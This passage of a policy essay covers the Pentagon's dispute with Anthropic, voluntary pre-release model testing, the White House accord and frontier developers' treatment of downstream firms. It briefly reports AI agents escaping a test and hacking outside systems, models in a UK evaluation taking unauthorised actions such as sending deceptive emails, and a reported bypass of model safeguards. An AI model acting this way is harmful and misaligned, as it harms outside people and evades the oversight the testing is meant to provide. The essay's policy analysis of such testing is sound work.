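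The D.C. Circuit was more forgiving, accepting that Hegseth could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude. It also accepted that a hearing after the decision was enough because he had reason to act quickly. According to Anthropic's later petition, the majority treated procedural shortfalls as harmless because an earlier hearing would not have changed his mind. That is a poor reason to skip a hearing, since any official who had already decided could give it.

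The court also doubted that the designation had done much damage, as Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion since its exclusion. Lin thought the company's growth was weak evidence about the damage, because she had blocked most of the measures on 26 March, less than a month after they began. Anthropic had estimated that the full set of measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

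### Appeals since September

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case before either the same three judges or the full court (*en banc*). It argues that the majority "transformed a statute aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that covers nearly every contractor. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026) in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court is not known to have answered by the end of November.

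The government had appealed against Lin's preliminary order in California, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No settlement is known. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as complaining that Anthropic does not allow its software to be used for battlefield management or weapons development. Both complaints go beyond the two refusals in the court record.

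### The Pentagon's case

In a democracy, voters choose the people who decide how to use force and can remove them, but they cannot remove a company's chief executive. The armed forces already have to obey the Constitution, statutes and the laws of war, and Congress can add further limits if it thinks these are too weak. A company that adds its own limits is making public policy without a mandate. Katsas made the same point about weighing the dangers of a new technology: "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" the balance.

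A commander may rely on a weapon, a communications system and a planning tool that each contain a different company's AI. If every developer prohibited different uses, officers would have to check several companies' rules during a battle. The dispute over Claude's use in one operation ended without any interruption, but it shows how a question about permitted use could arise at a bad moment.

The weakest part of this case is the word "lawful". In a classified programme, government lawyers usually decide what is lawful, and outsiders may never learn what they decided or be able to sue. Under an any-lawful-use term, the supplier therefore has to trust the government's own reading of the law. Even if the argument is correct, it only entitles the Pentagon to choose a different supplier, which Lin agreed it could do. It does not by itself justify telling a defence contractor what software to use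 in its civilian business.

### Anthropic's case

A company may normally decide what it sells and on what terms. An engine maker, for example, can refuse to approve its engine for a speed at which it might break apart. Anthropic knows more than any customer about how Claude fails. It accepted that the government makes military decisions, agreed to most of what the Pentagon asked, and offered to help it move to a competitor. Anthropic also has a right to tell the public why it objects, which matters because the public would otherwise know little about what the military wants to do with AI.

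The engine comparison works for autonomous weapons but less well for surveillance. Tests could help to establish whether Claude can identify a target reliably, and the department might one day show that Anthropic is wrong. But an AI company has no special authority on whether the state should be able to profile its citizens, which is a moral and political question. Anthropic may still decline to take part, as any citizen may, but its technical knowledge does less to justify that refusal.

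Selling with conditions also differs from refusing to sell, because a military that has spent a year building its systems around Claude will find it hard to switch when a disagreement arises, whereas without Claude it would have built them around something else. Anthropic can fairly reply that the department accepted both limits from the start and later asked to change the terms itself.

### Who defines the public interest?

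Zelikow and colleagues expected governments to ask for duties on the public's behalf. They did not discuss what should happen if the company believes it is protecting the public from the government. The any-lawful-use term is a kind of public duty, similar to a common carrier's, except that the developer owes it to only one customer, the state.

A contract clause is a weak way to protect citizens from surveillance. Anthropic's limits restrained the Pentagon only while it used Claude. Once the work moved to other models, protection depended on what those suppliers would permit. A statute would bind the government whichever model it used, and would answer the objection that a private company was making policy. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. If Congress passed such a law, a developer could accept a term allowing any lawful use with much less to worry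 about.

Until then, the parties to a contract could at least deal with the two kinds of limit separately. For a limit based on reliability, they could name the tests a model must pass before the military may use it for the restricted purpose. For a limit based on principle, they could define the forbidden use concretely, for example by capping the number of people whose records an agency may combine without a warrant, and name someone outside both organisations to settle disputes. Neither step would help with an urgent decision in combat, so they would also need to specify in the contract whose view prevails until the dispute is resolved.

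### Can a company be both essential and excluded?

Lin saw a contradiction in Hegseth's ultimatum. Using the Defense Production Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the designation meant treating it as a danger. A supplier can be both, as when a country depends on a foreign gas pipeline because it has no alternative and fears the owner for the same reason. But someone who sincerely feared sabotage would be unlikely to force the suspected saboteur to keep supplying the armed forces, so the two threats make more sense as ways of putting pressure on the company.

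The government's later behaviour was just as mixed. According to Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In April the administration discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos Preview, the model that completed the British institute's simulated attack. News reports at the time, cited by Lin, indicated that the National Security Agency had begun using it, although the agency is part of the Defense Department, which had told its staff a month earlier to remove Anthropic's products. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was a "separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and repairing software weaknesses.

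Like the British institute, the US government needed Anthropic for some work and could use other suppliers for the rest. Hegseth could tell Amodei that he had many other suppliers for general military use, and he was largely right, although switching took about seven months. A government that excludes a company from all work has to break its own rule when it needs something only that company can do, and it then negotiates with a supplier it has publicly called a threat. It would do better to exclude the company only from specific uses, such as weapons systems, and leave defensive work open.

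### How exclusion affects other firms

More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked what the measures meant for them, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model in work for the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared being treated similarly without any prior findings. The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves some of this uncertainty unresolved. Contractors may not use Claude to perform a defence contract, but it is unclear whether that covers an accounting program that runs on Claude and handles the contract's invoices. The National Law Review expects that some contractors will stop using Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

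So far there is little sign that the dispute has deterred frontier developers from defence work. OpenAI signed within hours, and the Pentagon found enough suppliers to replace Claude. The ban is more likely to affect the terms developers ask for. After seeing Anthropic's experience, a company may negotiate more quietly or accept wording that restates the law.

The risks look different to a company that has not yet taken a defence contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The company estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, at least 20 times as much. A developer can't fully avoid that risk by staying out of defence, because section 4713 applies to "any person" whose products end up in government systems, including through contractors. But negotiating directly with the Pentagon makes a dispute more likely, and the contract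 alone is too small to compensate for the added risk.

A government could make defence work more attractive by agreeing in advance what happens if talks fail. The contract might limit the department's response to a refused term to ending its purchases, after a fixed period in which the company helps it switch suppliers. The government could still exclude a supplier for real tampering, but only after presenting evidence and holding a hearing, except in an emergency. The Pentagon would give up some leverage, but it used that leverage in full against Anthropic and still did not get the term it wanted.

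## Government testing before release and the White House accord

While the Pentagon was treating Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, other officials were reviewing the company's newest models before release. By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had each obtained the government's informal approval before putting their most powerful models on general release, which *AI+ Government* (Axios, 2026) says would have been unthinkable a few months earlier. No statute required the companies to seek this approval. They had signed voluntary testing agreements, and President Trump had set up a voluntary review by executive order, but they also had reason to fear the consequences of refusing.

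### The Commerce Department's agreements

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the Commerce Department. It succeeded the US AI Safety Institute, which made the first testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. Knowledge Hub Media (2026) reports that CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes them as voluntary agreements to test models before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

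Rosen and Covino point out in their policy memo *After Mythos* that the agreements appear to cover only models that companies intend to release. Developers usually use their best models internally first, and may never sell some of them. A company could therefore use a model in its own research for months without giving CAISI a chance to test it. Rosen and Covino want CAISI to negotiate access to these internal models too.

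### What the June order offers

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It created a category called the "covered frontier model", for models with advanced cyber capabilities, and gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review. The order sets out a sequence:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model.
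2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, using a classified test of the model's cyber skills.
3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer then releases the model to "trusted partners", whom it has helped the government choose, so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

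The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer than a month. The order lets AI developers of any size take part. But the threshold is classified, and officials share it only "as appropriate", so a small company may not know whether its model is close to it.

The order's test covers only cyber skills, a narrower range than CAISI's agreements cover. CAISI also has a smaller role than its experience would suggest. The NSA director makes the decision, and the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is one of several bodies that help design the process.

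The order does not specify what officials may do if a model does badly in the review. It rules out using the review as a basis for compulsory licensing or approval, but it leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. Officials can ask a developer to delay or fix a model, and if the developer refuses, the Commerce Department can still consider export restrictions.

Developers gain some influence over who gets early access, and they are promised confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property. They may also gain customers, because the order directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But developers get no money, no protection from lawsuits, and no assurance that the government will leave a model alone once it has passed.

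Industry bargained over the terms with some success. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) reports that a draft in May allowed the government 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised the final order, according to Newsday. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it, but complained that the administration was having to "redo something it hastily dismantled in its first year". His complaint had some basis, since Trump had revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to share safety test results.

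### How voluntary was the GPT-5.6 delay?

OpenAI went through an improvised version of this review before officials had finished designing it. The company held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the White House's request, negotiated with the government, and then announced a wide release in early July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the process "very productive". The White House said on 7 July that it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision to release.

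OpenAI had a legal right to refuse, but it had just seen the government place export restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, after Amazon reported a way round the safeguards on one of them. A source told Axios that officials might have avoided those restrictions if they and the companies had already agreed how to grade such weaknesses.

In SmarterX's *Government Wants a Stake in AI Labs*, the AI consultant Paul Roetzer calls the June order "wink, wink voluntary" because a company that refuses might lose government contracts. OpenAI had more to fear from an export restriction like Anthropic's. Officials are not known to have threatened it with one, and Altman had his own reasons to be careful, telling CNBC that a developer needs to be confident in its safety claims. Even so, OpenAI could not have been sure that refusing would have no consequences.

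The White House's statement also meant that OpenAI could not claim the government had cleared GPT-5.6 if the model later caused harm, even though the company had accepted a delay. Under a licensing system, OpenAI would at least have known which tests it had to pass, and it could have challenged the decision in court.

### A framework the public cannot read

On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The administration did not publish the framework, although only the benchmark and threshold are classified. A White House official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that the other parts being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

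Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, pieced together some of the framework's terms from other press reports and people familiar with the process. The framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and present national security risks, but defines neither phrase clearly. Companies should submit a version as close as possible to the one they will launch. During the review, they must keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit their own employees' access.

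Testing a nearly finished model gives more relevant results, because small changes in training can alter its behaviour. But by then the company may have announced a launch date and reserved computing capacity for customers, so a serious finding will be expensive to act on. The company may also have been using earlier versions internally for months. Nolan notes that an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July and hacked other organisations' systems.

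The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. The omission is odd on security grounds, because a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. A voluntary American review would probably not have attracted the Chinese developers that most worry American officials, but it could have covered American developers. Some makers of open models fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

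Twenty-eight organisations asked Trump in September to publish the framework, in a letter released by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the liberal Center for American Progress. They accepted that officials might need to withhold some details, but argued that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies. The argument is strong because a start-up cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen. Officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish the timetable, the definitions and the consequences of failing.

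Strict security during the tests is easier to defend, because government testers can cause some of the harm they are trying to prevent. In July Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to measure their cyber skills. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

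### Paying for the tests

CAISI had an operating budget of $15 million in mid-2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI needed $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under Trump's AI action plan. Rosen and Covino also call for at least $84 million, and for a law establishing CAISI's authority. A bipartisan House bill proposed $100 million a year for three years for a standards centre. By comparison, Anthropic earned $84 million in about 11 hours in the third quarter of 2026.

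The shortage affects what CAISI can ask of a developer. An agency that cannot afford enough computing power or specialists has to borrow them from the company it is testing, and may have to accept the company's choice of tests. Thirty days is also little time for a small staff if two developers submit models in the same month.

Congress could charge the developers instead. If the six companies that signed the White House accord shared the $69 million shortfall equally, each would pay $11.5 million a year. American drug companies pay fees that help fund reviews of their medicines. Such fees can make a regulator too eager to please the companies that fund it, so Congress would do better to set them by law than let CAISI negotiate them.

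### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names the executives as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Microsoft had accepted government testing in May, so a company can join one voluntary arrangement without joining the other.

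The one-page accord contains four promises. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models do not break into other systems. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check them again. An independent committee of the company's board will receive the results and see that managers fix any problems.

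The accord has no legal force and sets no penalty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Its signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer sets an alarm to go off when a model probes an outside network more than 50 times in an hour. An auditor could confirm that the alarm sounds at the 51st attempt, even though a capable model might need only one. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither sets a common testing method nor provides for a government-appointed auditor. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves.

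The accord resembles the rules for company accounts, which also rely on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it lacks the sanctions that back those rules. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, American companies listed on the stock market have had to follow the accounting rules by law. A separate board inspects their auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies false accounts can go to prison.

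### What Clayton's task force has done

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees company accounts, and he has rejected calls to pause AI development, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The force's other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael of the Pentagon.

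On 15 October, the task force adopted a charter giving it 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers and discussed no new laws or rules. Clayton will help run a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system for developers to report hacks, failed safeguards and other incidents.

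Michael is an awkward choice for that job. Anthropic would have to report its failures to him promptly and in detail, knowing he had cited its public criticism in his memo calling the company a supply-chain risk. A reporting office outside the Pentagon would probably learn more.

Clayton has publicly gone further than the accord by saying the task force is considering compulsory reporting. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he cites as an example of why 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted to the State Department during testing. The Justice Department set up its own task force in November to target foreign states, criminals and fraudsters who misuse American AI, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). That task force does not appear to have a role in checking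 what the signatories promised.

On 3 December, officials met the signatories and announced dates for some of the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account.

| Promise in the accord | Date announced on 3 December |
|---|---|
| Controls that monitor models | Announce a process by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
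| Internal team that checks the controls | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent board committee | "Aim to" meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance |

The dates let anyone check whether a company has kept its promises, at least formally. In January, for example, people will be able to ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. It will be harder to learn what the auditor found, because the reports go to the company's board and the accord contains no promise to publish them.

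The FTC may also find it easier to bring a deception case over a dated promise, because "we will hire an auditor by 31 December" is more specific than a commitment to safety. Ferguson chairs the FTC and helps lead the task force, so he is well placed to bring such a case, though he might hesitate to sue companies whose cooperation the task force needs.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two weeks before the accord, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators in its work, in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. This could go further than the accord, and Altman promised that OpenAI would make the same commitment.

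An evaluator who works inside a developer could see a model during training and watch how staff use it before release. That would help close the gap that Rosen and Covino found in the CAISI agreements. An auditor who checks the controls once a year might miss a model that the company trained and abandoned between visits.

The value of the offer depends on the evaluators' rights. The compliance officer at United Launch Alliance had powers under an FTC order, but an embedded evaluator is there only with the company's permission. If the company can choose the evaluator, limit what it sees and end its contract, the evaluator has a reason to soften criticism. A government could easily improve the arrangement by asking for a right to report serious dangers directly to CAISI and a ban on dismissing an evaluator for doing so.

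### How long do voluntary pledges last?

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it will manage the dangers of its models. It dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

There is a reasonable argument for the change. If one careful developer stops and the others carry on, a less careful company may release an equally dangerous model a few months later. But the old pledge was valuable because it would have applied when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it without needing anyone else's consent.

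In the same month, Anthropic refused to give up its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, although the Pentagon was threatening to ban it from defence work. So a company may keep one voluntary commitment under heavy pressure while abandoning another. Outsiders could not easily have predicted which one the company would keep, so pledges are a poor basis for government plans.

A shared pledge like the accord partly addresses the worry about competitors, because six companies accept the same burden. It would be harder to sustain if one of them withdrew or if a company that had not signed took the lead. A later president could also end the June 2026 review as easily as Trump ended Biden's reporting rules.

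### Binding rules in Illinois and Europe

Legislatures can make similar duties compulsory. Illinois's SB 315 treats outside audits of frontier developers as a legal duty, so a company could not drop them by rewriting its own policy. Congress is the main threat to state measures like this. Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, describes a bipartisan draft that would temporarily override certain state AI laws. The House bill would also have required large developers to file risk plans before releasing new models. The bill has stalled over how far to override the states, according to Enterprise DNA (2026), a consultancy.

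The European Union's AI Act applies to developers that sell in Europe, wherever they are based. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

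The Act also covers what the June order leaves open. The Commission can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter rate for a year, a 3% fine would be about $2 billion.

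European law also has gaps. Developers still do most of the testing, and a company may be able to avoid the rules by keeping a model out of the European market. The Commission, like CAISI, faces the difficulty of finding specialists who can challenge a developer's results. But a developer knows in advance who can order it to act, and can appeal the order in court.

### Turning a pledge into a condition

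Where no such law exists, an agency could copy the accord's promises into a contract, a lease or a loan agreement. Biden's order on federal sites included plans for similar evaluation agreements. The wording would need to be more precise than the accord's. The agency would have to approve the auditor, specify what the audit must cover and require a copy of the findings within a fixed time. It would also need a penalty it was willing to use.

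Defence contracts are too small to carry that penalty, so an agency would do better to attach it to land, power or credit. It could require the audit before a data centre opens on federal land, and charge extra rent for each month a later audit is overdue.

The condition should relate to the support. An agency that leases a site to a company can easily justify testing the models trained or run there, but would find it harder to justify inspecting everything the company does elsewhere. Only a statute would cover models kept on private land, or a developer that wanted no support.

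Developers might accept enforceable testing more readily if the government also made binding commitments. An agency could promise to finish within 30 days, give reasons for any objection, and not seek restrictions on a model that had passed unless new evidence appeared. OpenAI got none of these assurances when it delayed GPT-5.6. They would place little burden on the government unless its tests were unreliable.

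## Companies that build on frontier models

Government testing may protect the public from dangerous models, but it doesn't help downstream firms, the businesses that build products on frontier models. These firms usually pay for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests to the developer's model. According to *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, roughly half the start-ups in two recent groups backed by the investor Y Combinator were building AI applications. Many of them compete with the developers' own applications.

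### How a developer can harm its customers

A developer can cut off a downstream firm's access to its model, raise the price, slow the service, or give its own application a new version weeks before anyone else gets it. A delay is harder to prove than a cut-off, because the developer can nearly always find a technical reason for it.

A developer can learn from its customers too. Suppose a start-up sells a tool that checks insurance claims, and its requests to the model double every month. The developer can see that the market is growing before other competitors do. It may also be able to study the requests to learn how to build a similar tool, unless its contract forbids this.

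Investments create a similar temptation. Ramzanali and Rajan point out that OpenAI's start-up fund invested in Harvey, which makes software for lawyers and uses OpenAI's models among others. OpenAI would therefore gain if Harvey did better than other legal start-ups, but Ramzanali and Rajan give no evidence that OpenAI has favoured Harvey.

Cloud companies can cause the same harm through how they allocate chips. In January 2025, Federal Trade Commission staff published a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Ramzanali and Rajan cite the study's finding that one cloud company gave a start-up lower priority for leading chips so that it could serve its AI partner. A duty that binds only the developer would not cover this, so a government that supports both the developer and its cloud partner should put the duty on both.

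### Anthropic and Windsurf

Windsurf made a coding assistant that let users choose among several developers' models. By April 2025 it had annualized revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was negotiating to buy it for about $3 billion. In early June, about a month after the press reported a deal, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it supplied to Windsurf for three versions of its Claude model. Windsurf had less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Windsurf wrote before Cognition, another coding company, bought it.

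Windsurf found some capacity at other companies that host Claude, but not enough to meet demand. It stopped offering the three models directly to free and trial users, who could still use them through their own Anthropic accounts. It also cut its rate for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Windsurf said it had always been willing to pay for Claude.

Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also blamed a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The shortage may have been real, but it does not explain why Anthropic cut Windsurf's access rather than another customer's.

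OpenAI's purchase then fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, and on 14 July Cognition agreed to buy the rest of the company. Two days later Windsurf announced that all its paying users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. Windsurf still competed with Anthropic's own coding tool, Claude Code, so the timing suggests that Anthropic had objected mainly to OpenAI owning Windsurf. Extra computing capacity may also have helped Anthropic provide the access.

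### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the coding tool Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. It explained its reasons in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*. The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract provided for, 76 days. It would not supply Cursor with any new models during that period.

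OpenAI said it could not trust SpaceX to keep to its terms. Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI added that its forthcoming model, Astra, was so powerful that the company would be more accountable for how customers used it.

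Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure for our business". He also said OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Analysts thought OpenAI had a commercial motive as well. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that the decision turned access to models into a competitive weapon and strengthened OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex.

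OpenAI had factual grounds for its concern about distillation, but the planned cut-off would have only partly addressed it. Developers could still have used OpenAI's models inside Cursor through their own accounts. They would have accepted OpenAI's terms directly, but SpaceX's software would presumably still have handled the models' answers.

On 12 November, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new end date, as Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports. The two companies announced a new agreement on 2 December. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. The agreement strengthens protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their answers. The companies have not published those protections or disclosed the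 financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

Cursor's users therefore kept the models they already had, but Cursor could not offer Astra directly for about three months after its release in early September. That is most of the time the best open-weight models usually take to match the best closed ones.

OpenAI has not explained why it changed its mind. According to Clubic, the news site TechCrunch speculated that OpenAI wanted more revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX would like to rent computing to OpenAI. Anthropic reportedly already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing. If TechCrunch's guesses are right, Cursor kept its supply partly because its new owner had something to offer in return, whereas Windsurf had no such owner in June 2025.

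### A price squeeze

A developer can also drive out a competitor while continuing to supply it. Suppose a developer charges the maker of a coding tool $6 for the model use each job requires, and charges customers $7 a job for its own coding tool. Both companies spend $2 a job on everything else, such as customer support. In the table, running the model is assumed to cost the developer $3 a job.

| Per job | Developer's own tool | Competitor's tool |
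|---|---|---|
| Model use | $3 | $6 |
| Other costs | $2 | $2 |
| Total cost | $5 | $8 |
| Price to the user | $7 | $7 |
| Result | $2 profit | $1 loss |

The competitor loses $1 on every job even though it is just as efficient as the developer at everything except running the model, which it cannot do itself. If it raises its price to $8, users can get the same job for $7 elsewhere.

The squeeze also reduces the developer's profit by $1 on each job it takes from the competitor, because it earns $3 from the model when the competitor does the job and only $2 when its own tool does. That makes sense if the developer expects to charge more once the competitor has gone, or if it values the users for other reasons. But the low price may also bring in people who would never have paid $8, in which case the developer is making money by selling a cheaper product.

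Requiring the developer to charge its own division $6 would change little, because the money would stay inside the company, as it would with Northrop's rocket motors. A better option is an imputation rule, which requires the price of the developer's application to cover the model price outsiders pay plus the application's other costs. In the example, the developer would have to cut the model price to $5 or raise the application's price to $8. If it raised the application's price, users would pay $1 more per job, so the rule can protect competitors at users' expense.

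Subscriptions make the rule harder to apply. A $140 monthly subscription works out at $7 a job for someone who runs 20 jobs a month, and $3.50 for someone who runs 40. An auditor would need to know how many jobs subscribers actually ran to tell whether the developer was squeezing its competitors.

### Why US antitrust law seldom helps

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to monopolise a market by unfair means. American courts have been reluctant to use it to make companies supply their competitors.

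In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), a law firm complained that Verizon, which owned New York's local telephone network, had given rival telephone companies poor access to it. The Supreme Court rejected the claim, holding that even a monopolist may generally choose whom it deals with. The judges thought that forced sharing could discourage investment and help competitors collude, and that courts were poorly placed to set prices and terms.

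The Court left a narrow exception based on *Aspen Skiing* (1985), in which a ski company abandoned a profitable joint ticket with its smaller neighbour and would not sell it lift tickets even at the full retail price. Windsurf's situation was similar in some ways, since Anthropic ended an arrangement with a customer that was willing to pay. But Windsurf would first have had to prove that Anthropic had monopoly power. Anthropic's share of spending on model APIs in 2025 was 40%, according to figures from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures cited by Ramzanali and Rajan, and American courts usually look for a share well over half. Anthropic could also have argued that it lost nothing by refusing, because it could sell the scarce computing capacity to someone else.

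*Pacific Bell v. linkLine* (2009) largely ruled out claims about price squeezes. AT&T's subsidiary sold wholesale connections to small internet providers and competed with them for subscribers. The Supreme Court held that a company with no antitrust duty to supply its competitors does not break the law by leaving them too small a margin, unless its retail price is itself predatory. A price is predatory only if it is below the company's own costs and the company is likely to recover its losses later. In the coding example, the developer charges $7 for a job that costs it $5, so its price is not predatory and the competitor would lose.

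### How European law differs

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids companies from abusing a dominant position. In *TeliaSonera* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that a price squeeze can be an abuse even if the company had no duty to supply its competitors. European officials ask whether an equally efficient competitor could make a profit at the dominant company's prices. In the coding example, such a competitor could not. The dominant company can still defend itself by showing that its prices bring customers benefits that outweigh the harm.

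A refusal to supply has traditionally been harder to challenge. Under *Bronner* (1998), a competitor must show, among other things, that it cannot do without the product. The Court relaxed this requirement in February 2025, in a case about Google's refusal to let a car-charging app work with Android Auto. If a dominant company has built a platform for outside businesses to use, a competitor may not need to prove that the platform is indispensable. A model API looks very much like such a platform.

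In Europe, Windsurf would still have had to prove that Anthropic was dominant. The European Commission rarely finds a company dominant if its market share is below 40%, so Anthropic would have been a borderline case. Another European law, the Digital Markets Act, puts duties on large "gatekeepers" without requiring proof of dominance. Its list of services, written in 2022, covers cloud computing and virtual assistants but does not name AI models.

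### What a condition on support could add

Ramzanali and Rajan want an American neutrality rule for AI models. The rule would bar a developer from unreasonably discriminating in access, speed, price or quality between similar customers, or between those customers and its own applications. They model the rule on net neutrality, under which a broadband company may not slow down a website because it competes with the company's own services. They suggest that Congress could pass the rule, the FTC could issue it, a court could impose it after an antitrust violation, or the companies could adopt it voluntarily.

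Governments could also impose this duty as a condition of support. Officials would not need to prove that a developer was a monopolist or had harmed anyone, because the developer would accept the duty in exchange for land, power or credit. In 1956, AT&T agreed to license its patents without any court finding that it had broken the law.

Net neutrality shows the risk of relying on regulators rather than lease conditions. The Federal Communications Commission adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025. A developer and its customers could plan more easily around a ten-year lease condition, though a later administration could still agree to drop it.

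Downstream firms could not count on antitrust law to enforce the condition. Verizon had a statutory duty to share its network when Trinko sued, and the Supreme Court held that breaking this duty did not violate antitrust law. The agreement should therefore let downstream firms take complaints to an arbitrator who can order the developer to restore service and pay compensation.

### Comparing the duties

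| Duty | What it guards against | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Non-discrimination | Worse price, speed or access than the developer's own applications get | Someone has to decide which customers are comparable |
| Published terms | Secret deals with favoured customers | The published terms may be bad for everyone |
| Notice before cut-off | Sudden loss of a model | The customer still loses the model in the end |
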